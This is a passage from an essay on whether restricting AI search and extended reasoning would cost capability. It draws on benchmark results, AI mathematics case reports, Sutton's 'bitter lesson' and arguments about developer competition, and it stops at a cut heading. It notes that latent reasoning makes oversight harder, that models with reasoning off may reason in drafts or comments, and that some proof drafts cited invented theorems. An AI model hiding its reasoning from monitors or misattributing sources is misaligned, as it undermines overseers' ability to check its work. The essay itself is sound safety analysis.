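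Letting a model keep more of its earlier reasoning can matter as much as letting it think longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which an agent must work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, at a total cost of $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 at the lower "high" setting when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports that the same two changes roughly tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while it wrote fewer tokens. A rule that allowed unlimited reasoning but erased it after every action could therefore greatly reduce capability on long tasks.

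### Training the gain back into direct answers

Snell and colleagues expected developers to train language models on the results of extra test-time compute, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its tree search. If that training captured the full benefit of the extra compute, a ban on written reasoning would eventually not reduce a model's capability at the time of use.

Developers can try to train a model to reason without writing out the steps in several ways. One is to train it on questions paired with only the final answers that a reasoning model reached. Another, internalized chain of thought, starts with full written solutions and removes steps as training proceeds, so that the network has to do the missing work in its activations.

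Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, changed only the order, telling models to give the answer first and then justify it. The software can stop the model as soon as the answer appears, before it generates the justification. The instruction improved accuracy in 84.6% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Sin and colleagues then trained ten open models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems, rewarding them for predicting the justification but not directly for the answer. The table shows accuracy for two models, each the largest in its family, with plain direct answers, with the instruction alone and after training.

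| Benchmark | Llama-3.3 (70B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 (school competition) | 19.8% → 28.7% → 28.7% | 27.8% → 30.7% → 32.4% |
| AMC 12 (harder competition) | 20.3% → 26.9% → 27.7% | 20.3% → 20.7% → 22.5% |
| HMMT February (advanced competition) | 6.7% → 9.9% → 11.8% | 8.4% → 8.4% → 8.9% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 34.3% → 35.8% → 36.0% | 46.7% → 47.7% → 47.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 49.9% → 49.2% → 50.1% | 49.9% → 62.7% → 63.6% |
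| MMLU-Pro (mixed knowledge) | 52.3% → 53.4% → 53.1% | 66.0% → 65.9% → 65.5% |

Asking a model to give reasons after its answer can improve the answer. Sin and colleagues suggest that a network already prepares for later tokens while it computes the current one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. A model that has to justify its answer may therefore do some of the necessary work before it answers. Asking instead for a summary or a statement of confidence helped less, so the effect doesn't come just from a longer instruction.

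Sin and colleagues report relative percentages, which make the gains look larger. The instruction alone improved Llama's HMMT score by nearly 50% in relative terms, but by only three points. They also didn't compare the method directly with ordinary written reasoning, so their results don't show what share of the loss it recovers. Lei and colleagues found that suppressing written reasoning lowered mathematics scores by 12 to 51 points, though they tested other models and problems. Most of the gains in the table are small compared with losses of that size.

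Sin and colleagues acknowledge that direct answers remain limited on tasks that need deep algorithmic search, such as HMMT. The method therefore recovers little on the kind of task where a ban on search should matter most. Its success would also be a problem for the safety proposal, because a model that learns to do more work before its first token may be learning to search internally.

### Reasoning in hidden activations

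In latent reasoning, a model carries out a long computation without writing the steps in words. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) distinguishes two designs. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. A model with continuous thoughts produces a series of hidden vectors instead of written steps and feeds each one back in as input.

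In theory, loops can replace a large part of a chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a model with *L* loops writes out only every *L*-th state of its computation. With 50 loops, a 1,000-step calculation would leave 20 visible tokens. The right weights may be hard to find through training when *L* is large, because the written examples then skip most of the steps.

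Latent reasoning has had some success at small scale. LOTUS, the looped model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), with up to 3 billion parameters, was about as accurate as the same kind of model with written reasoning. It finished the thinking phase 2.5 times faster on reasoning chains of mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster on chains in ordinary language. Earlier latent methods had fallen further behind written reasoning as models grew.

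LOTUS doesn't show that latent reasoning is better at equal compute. Its speed comparison measures waiting time, and a model that refines many hidden positions at once can do a lot of arithmetic in a short time. LOTUS also learned from written chains of thought, so training it still required good written reasoning.

Results for a programming model are less favourable. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that running the layers one extra time worked best. The extra loop alone raised scores on reasoning-heavy benchmarks by less than ten points, but combining it with a written chain of thought raised them by more than the sum of the two separate gains. For that model, hidden computation replaces written reasoning poorly but is useful alongside it, so developers have a reason to adopt loops even without a ban.

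If a ban covered only written steps, developers could respond by adding loops, and the remaining reasoning would be harder for people to monitor. A cap on serial depth would limit the looping. If the cap were twice GPT-4's depth, a network as deep as GPT-4 could run its layers twice, but not 50 times.

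## Case reports: search in AI results in mathematics, code and algorithm discovery

AI companies have used some of their largest amounts of test-time compute to work on open problems in mathematics and to find better algorithms. Reports of these results usually describe what generated the candidate answers and what checked them, so they indicate what a developer would have to give up under each kind of ban. Only a few reports compare the system with a version that searches less.

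### Hand-written search around a checker

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, proves olympiad geometry theorems. A hand-written deduction engine works out what follows from the given diagram. If the theorem isn't among the consequences, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. Ordinary code keeps the most promising additions and extends them, as in beam search. The engine only makes valid deductions, so any proof it completes is correct.

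AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, covers more of mathematics because it works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof is a series of small steps called tactics. After each step, Lean lists what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. AlphaProof's network learned to suggest tactics through reinforcement learning, and a tree search like AlphaZero's tries them out. On hard problems, the system also generates variants and trains on them before it returns to the original. A rule that allowed search in training but not in use would have to specify whether this counts as training or use.

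FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, two more DeepMind systems, search for programs. They run an evolutionary loop:

1. The code picks some good programs from a stored population.
2. A language model reads them and writes a new version.
3. An automatic scorer runs the new program and gives it a number, such as how few containers it needs to pack a set of boxes.
4. The code stores the new program if it scores well, so that later versions can build on it.

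In plain repeated sampling, by contrast, every attempt starts from scratch.

All four systems use external search, so even the mildest ban would stop them in their present form. They also need a reliable way to check answers, which much of mathematics lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object for a program to score. Even when there is an object to score, the scoring program may be faulty. In July 2026, the maintainers of one benchmark of such problems removed two because the checkers couldn't reliably recognize correct solutions. Another benchmark accepts a formula if it matches a reference value very precisely, so it needs a language model to reject answers that simply contain that value. A strong search is good at finding loopholes like this, as Snell and colleagues found with beam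 search.

### A proof-finding agent with and without its search tools

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system, to test how much specialized search adds to a general language model.

The basic version runs many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general Google model, without sharing work between them. Each copy reasons in writing, edits a draft proof, has Lean check it, and uses the error messages to correct it. The model can mark gaps in the draft with "sorry", which Lean accepts for the time being. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note with lessons from the session, and the next session continues from that draft.

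The full version adds AlphaProof and an evolutionary loop. The model can send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The copies also share a population of drafts, as in AlphaEvolve. The evolutionary loop requires comparing unfinished drafts, but Lean only checks whether a proof is complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model compare the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted its judgments into Elo ratings. The system then chose which drafts to work on next using a formula of the kind that guides AlphaZero's tree search.

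One of the problems concerns two sets of whole numbers: those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from each set make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for all large *N*. In an example run, the model planned a proof that they don't, and AlphaProof proved three of the four parts in ten minutes but failed on the most important one. The model identified this part as too big a step and split it into three smaller claims. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

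Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 problems associated with the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. They then tested the simpler versions on those nine. The basic version also solved all nine, but it cost more on the harder ones.

Without AlphaProof and the evolutionary loop, the basic version still proved all nine statements, though at greater expense. It matched the full version even though the problems were chosen from the full version's successes, which favoured the full version. The comparison leaves out the 344 problems that the full version failed to solve, some of which the basic version might have solved. The count of nine is also generous. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously settled.

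The basic version still searches a great deal. It makes many attempts, reasons at length in each and uses an exact checker to pick out a correct proof. The experiment therefore measures what specialized search adds to general search, not how well the model would do with one attempt or without written reasoning.

Where the full version failed, its highest-rated drafts often looked more promising than they were. Some moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the researchers told the model not to. Others relied on theorems that the model had invented but attributed to the literature. The ratings were therefore a poor guide for the evolutionary search. Lean rejected all of these drafts because they still contained gaps.

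Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent found proofs that depended on one reading of the word "density". Tsoukalas and colleagues corrected the statements, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

The system can also search for an algorithm and its proof together. In one optimization problem, the researchers let the agent change the schedule that sets the size of an algorithm's steps. The agent found a new schedule and proved that, with it, the algorithm's error after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, a better guarantee than any proved before.

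Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the full version on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and it proved 44. A later benchmark, OEIS Open, uses the same conjectures to compare language models. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, on this benchmark, a model in a simple loop with minimal tools was as accurate as one given helper agents, a persistent memory and a library of papers.

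### From formal search to general reasoning models

General models caught up with specialized search within a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2024, DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry, after people had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a formal search program. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, according to Scientific American, and DeepMind's scored the same.

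These models had no exact checker to confirm that a proof was complete. On the hardest problem, OpenAI's model responded that it had no answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, saw this as progress because the model didn't make up a solution. A model that can detect its own failed attempts can partly replace a checker, which makes search in ordinary language more useful.

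In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew of an arrangement slightly better than a simple grid and conjectured that nobody could improve on it. OpenAI gave the conjecture to a language model trained for general reasoning, which found a better arrangement after writing hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

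The finished proof is 18 pages long, far shorter than the model's working. A ban on extended reasoning would have ruled out that working, but a ban on hand-written search would have allowed it. The case also shows why formal search can be at a disadvantage. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), translating the result into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof uses a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite but Lean's library didn't contain.

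Outside search is still used, now often through instructions in a prompt. For one proof, OpenAI published the prompt, which told the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in enough effort. A rule against tree-search code wouldn't cover instructions in English, so the developer would have to limit the number of agents or the total computation.

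*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that organizes such agents into something like a research group. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and assigns them to separate lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review the results. They record failed approaches so that later attempts can take account of them. All the agents run on standard Gemini models, without AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve.

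Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with a version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor. One agent designs a method for proving an upper limit on the area, and a reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, proves that the method gives a valid limit. A coding agent writes the program, and another line of work then runs it as a branch-and-bound search, which divides the possibilities into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best answer. A general model can therefore write its own external search when a problem needs one. A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to restrict the code the model runs, which would also make the model less useful for ordinary programming.

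The co-mathematician scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the highest score at the time, compared with 19% for the underlying model. Teams of agents usually use much more computation than a single model, so the 29-point gain can't be credited entirely to how the agents divide the work.

A second attempt alone adds less. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, and 8 in total across both. Doubling the attempts therefore raises the score from 13% to 17%, assuming a perfect selector that picks the correct answer whenever either run finds it. The runs used different software, which may explain some of the difference in which problems they solved.

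Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialized systems to simple loops as language models improve. If so, banning hand-written search reduces capability in mathematics less than it would have in 2024, and banning extended reasoning reduces it more, because the models now do the search in the text they write.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Most reports of AI solving open problems come from the companies that built the models, which seldom disclose how many problems the models failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, set up a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős problems, selected 68 open conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt limited to 72 hours and $300. It could run programs, use helper agents and consult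 an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

A pricing mistake provides a rough test of a larger budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 instead of $300. With the extra money, Astra solved only one more conjecture, at a cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the benchmark score.

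They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. In all, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
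| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These costs suggest which problems Astra would have missed under a cap on test-time compute. With a limit of $100 per attempt, it would have solved only problem 74. A $300 limit would have added problem 126, and a $500 limit would have added problems 1 and 548. Problem 571 needed more than $600. These figures may overstate the effect of a cap, because the model could see its remaining budget and might have worked faster with a smaller one.

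Every attempt at the two easiest problems succeeded, so they didn't require repeated attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments, though they had examined the disproofs only superficially. Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to produce one success, so one attempt at each would probably have left at least one unsolved.

More spending brought sharply diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much, and solved two and a half times as many problems. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, it had completed two to five attempts at 56, for a total of 172 attempts. Most of these problems seem to have needed something other than a few more attempts.

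The scores may underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to put it into Lean. By October 29, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of the new solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. OpenAI used a different, unpublished model, and the budgets for individual problems are unknown, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more computation.

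### Hundreds of proofs and the problems left out

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results in mathematics and computer science. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. This is only a rough guide to the model's success rate, because some results are partial and OpenAI chose which to include.

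The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If that is right, the model searched within its own reasoning, without a team of agents or an external search program. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computation used on each problem. Sutherland said that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model to reproduce the results.

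Many of the proofs are also unverified. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It also reported that Sutherland had called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve, which would help show where long reasoning stops working.

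Some problems took far longer than the average. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking the proof took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI said it had spent millions of dollars of computing power on this and other prize problems. A cap at the average cost of a result would therefore have allowed many of the smaller results but probably excluded this one.

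It is also unclear how much the model did alone. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. If the ideas come from people or published papers, the result is weak evidence of how much search the model needed.

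Leaving out failures can make search look much cheaper than it is. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per result at Sol's prices, or $400 at Astra's. The figure seems to cover only problems the model solved. Counting only successes, Astra's two solutions in Epoch's benchmark run cost an average of about $230. Including the 66 failures raises the cost to about $10,000 per success.

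Few of these runs have a control without search. One would be fairly cheap to run on Epoch's benchmark, because its problems and software are public and Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts. Researchers could repeat those ten attempts with reasoning turned off for at most $3,000. They would also have to stop the agent from reasoning in its draft files and program comments, since models with reasoning turned off often reason elsewhere instead. If Astra then failed every time, extended reasoning would clearly be necessary for those two proofs.

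## The historical record: Sutton's "bitter lesson" and its critics

Few AI results in mathematics include a comparison with a system that searched less, but the history of AI offers a rougher comparison over a much longer period. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

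His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. When computing power is fixed, building in knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program, so researchers do it, and at first it works. Before long they have far more computation, and the built-in knowledge tends to make their programs worse at using it. Sutton gave four main cases.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
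|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Special features of the game, to reduce the need for search | Large-scale search, with position values learned through self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models that did more computation, then deep learning |
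| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks with very few built-in assumptions about images |

Sutton concluded that two kinds of method "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, namely search and learning.

### Applying the lesson to a ban on search

On this view, a developer who bans search gives up one of the two methods that scale. Competitors can use both, so the restricted systems should fall further behind as computation grows. By the exchange rate Jones measured in Hex, ten times the test-time compute adds about 425 Elo points. If training and test-time compute both grew tenfold, the gap would therefore widen by about that much, unless the restricted developer used the saved compute for more training or play was already nearly perfect.

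Sutton's essay supports this argument less well than it first seems. Two of his four cases, speech and vision, are successes for learning, and he doesn't mention any search by the finished systems. He also wrote that learning, like search, lets researchers use massive computation. Learning might therefore substitute for much of the search, as extra training did in Hex.

Sutton's cases also compare general methods with hand-coded knowledge. They don't compare learned systems that search with learned systems that don't. Even the chess programs that relied on human knowledge presumably searched, since nearly all chess programs look ahead and evaluate positions. Go comes closer to that comparison because researchers worked hard to avoid search, but they replaced it with human knowledge, not a trained network. The later experiments that switched off search in AlphaZero, Leela and AlphaGo Zero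 are much better evidence of what search adds to a learned system.

People also wrote the search code in Sutton's chess and Go examples, and a ban on internal search would still allow such code. But his reasoning suggests that hand-written search might not remain an adequate substitute for internal search. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) extends his principle by letting optimization design the learning system itself where possible. By the same logic, training might eventually produce a search procedure that beats one written by programmers. Olympiad mathematics may be an example, since general language models that reason in text overtook DeepMind's formal search system within a year.

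Finally, Sutton picked a few prominent cases after he knew how they had turned out. They support a tendency but not a law. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference that found "strong adherence" to his principles. That sample is broader, but it covers a single field and doesn't isolate the effect of search.

### How much progress computing power explains

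*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured the link between computing power and performance in five fields. The table shows the gain associated with ten times the computing power, and the share of the variation in performance that computing power explains.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
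| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The protein result is fragile because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate how much computation they used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because of sparse or implausible data. They also removed the time trend from BP's results, so the 85% covers only the variation that remained.

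In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year, or about 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. But programmers were also improving their software over the same years, so some of the gain attributed to computing power came from their work. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computation. They cite engineers' own tests as evidence that computing power does improve performance, but those tests don't show how much of the historical improvement would have happened with the old software.

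Weather forecasting fits Sutton's account less well. The forecasting systems in the study divide the atmosphere into blocks and solve equations from physics, and more computation allows smaller blocks and more simulations. These systems combined human knowledge with computing power, and neither search nor learning was the main use of the extra computation.

### Hardware and software in chess engines

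Running an old chess engine on a new computer helps separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster between those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation added 189 Elo points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list covering many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, which exaggerate differences between versions. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to play as well as Stockfish 13.

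Hippke then matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, on the same modern machine. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest.

| Engine and computer | Elo |
|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 PC | 2,415 |
| Rebel 6 on modern hardware | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 on modern hardware | 3,630 |

Faster hardware therefore accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points, or 23%. Rebel gained those 274 points from about 200 times the computation, or 119 points per tenfold increase. This is roughly half the figure that Thompson and colleagues found across the history of chess programs. Better software could explain much of the difference, though Rebel may also have gained less because its programmers had designed it for slower machines.

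The hardware share depends on the measure. In another test, Stockfish 13 played about as well as Rebel while examining 1/800 as many positions. Measured by the computation needed to reach that standard, software improved by a factor of 800 and hardware by a factor of 200. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share is then 44% instead of 23%. The share also depends on the period, because each doubling of computation adds fewer points than the last. Hippke estimated a hardware share of about 50% over 10 years and 22% over 25.

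Other studies also found that software played a large role. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarizes a 2013 report that attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware, though the chess estimates were very noisy. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old programs for satisfiability problems on new computers and new programs on old computers. They found that over two decades, better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

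Both old and new chess engines search, and better software includes better ways of choosing which moves to examine, so a large software share doesn't mean that search matters less. Recent versions of Stockfish also evaluate positions with a small neural network, so some of the software gain comes from learning. A developer who banned search would lose the benefit of both better and faster search algorithms.

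However, the diminishing returns weaken the prediction that restricted systems will fall ever further behind. If more computation adds less and less to a searching engine's strength, its lead over a searchless network could stop growing, and better training of the network could then reduce that lead. This is most likely in games where play is already close to perfect, while open-ended work may have no comparable limit on performance.

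### Brooks and other critics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after the essay appeared. He argued that deep learning's successes had moved the human work elsewhere instead of removing it. People still design the networks, label the training data and build specialized chips. In image recognition, they design convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thought that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from examples.

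Sutton's essay partly allows for this, since it accepts convolution and certain other built-in assumptions. So the disagreement is about how much people should build in. Leela's newer networks give some support to both men. Replacing convolution with a transformer removed a built-in assumption, as Sutton would recommend, but the designers also tailored the new network to chess.

Brooks's own lesson was to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. He noted that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain. A small robot may have too little power for much search, in which case banning search would make less difference.

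He also warned that computing power was no longer getting cheaper as quickly, which would weaken Sutton's main argument. Thompson and colleagues shared the concern, but they found that organizations had often increased their spending to get far more computation than falling prices alone would have given them. In chess, however, the cost of the leading systems peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell. The gap between restricted and unrestricted systems may therefore grow or not depending partly on how much developers are willing to spend.

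*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) argues that when data and computation are limited, fairly general built-in structures help a system learn from fewer examples. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but can't explain recent progress by itself.

Another objection is that Sutton's cases are too much alike. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) points out that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, similarly asks which problems are enough like the successful ones for the lesson to hold. Open-ended work seldom has the exact rules and clear results that make search effective in games. The game results could therefore overstate how much search would help with such work, at least until systems can predict its outcomes well.

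The lesson may also leave room for narrow systems, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested as a way to avoid mesa-optimizers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's claim but distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialization in it. As computation grows, developers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins. A developer could therefore train specialized systems without the hand-coded knowledge that Sutton criticized.

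### Sutton on language models

Many people have cited the essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton isn't convinced that these models follow his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that language models clearly use massive computation but also take in large amounts of human knowledge through their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as has happened to other methods that rely on human knowledge. He still thought that learning and search had "just won the day" over methods that rely on built-in knowledge, but he called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

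Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience, citing the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case. Working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", he said, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He granted that one can always start from human knowledge, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because researchers became locked into that approach.

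Sutton's preferred agent would be hard to reconcile with a ban on internal search. It has a policy, a way of estimating how well things are going, a representation of its current situation, and a learned model of its actions' consequences. He also considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. With these parts, an agent could compare possible actions by their real-world results, the kind of search that most worried Hubinger and colleagues. Patel's route could lead to the same problem, because a language model trained on the results of its own actions might also learn to predict them and use those predictions to plan.

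## The conduct of developers: would a restriction survive competition?

If Sutton is right, a developer that gives up search will fall behind competitors that keep it. Whether a developer would accept that depends on the alignment tax, which is what the developer loses by building a safer system instead of the best one it could have built without the restriction.

The tax can consist of worse performance, extra spending on staff and computing, or a later release. It is zero if the safe system is as good as the unsafe one. At the other extreme, making the system safe leaves it useless, and the developer has to choose between an unsafe system and none. The tax on restricting search probably depends on the task. Tests with written reasoning switched off suggest it is low for factual recall and high for mathematics, though those tests leave any internal search in place.

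A developer that restricts its system bears the whole loss in capability, but everyone shares the safety benefit. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both restrict their systems. Each still does better by ignoring the restriction, whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts the restriction, a developer can win customers by ignoring it. If the rival ignores it, a developer that adopts it loses customers, and the rival's system is still dangerous. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies considering slower development. The dilemma is weaker when the loss in capability is small, or when an unsafe system would mainly harm the company that built it.

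### Narrow services or agents that plan

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for comprehensive AI services, an approach that could keep the loss of capability small. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own goals. In his approach, developers build many systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The services are general as a collection, because some of them help to develop new ones. AI could then speed up AI research without any single system that improves itself. Developers could still offer agents as products for particular jobs, but the arrangement doesn't need a central agent.

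In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that "tool AIs", which only supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action, would lose to agents in competition. He expected them to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person gets more done. Second, the ability to choose actions also improves thinking, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up.

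Developers have mostly behaved as Gwern predicted. Reasoning models decide how long to work on a problem and what to try next, and companies now sell agents that run programs and use websites. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Drexler's division of labour has also appeared to some extent. Google's AI co-mathematician divides its work among specialized agents, but the networks underneath are general models.

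Neither argument is directly about search. A route-planning service would search even in Drexler's arrangement, and one of Gwern's agents could in principle act on stored heuristics. Drexler's proposal fits best with the narrower restriction, which forbids only search over real-world outcomes for a learned goal. A service that proves theorems, for example, doesn't need to consider what will happen in the world. But someone still has to combine the services to run a project. If a person does it, the project moves at human speed, as Gwern objected, and if an AI system does it, the system has to compare real-world outcomes. The tax on narrow services therefore depends largely on how much customers would pay to have the coordination done for them.

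### Turning lost compute into lost time

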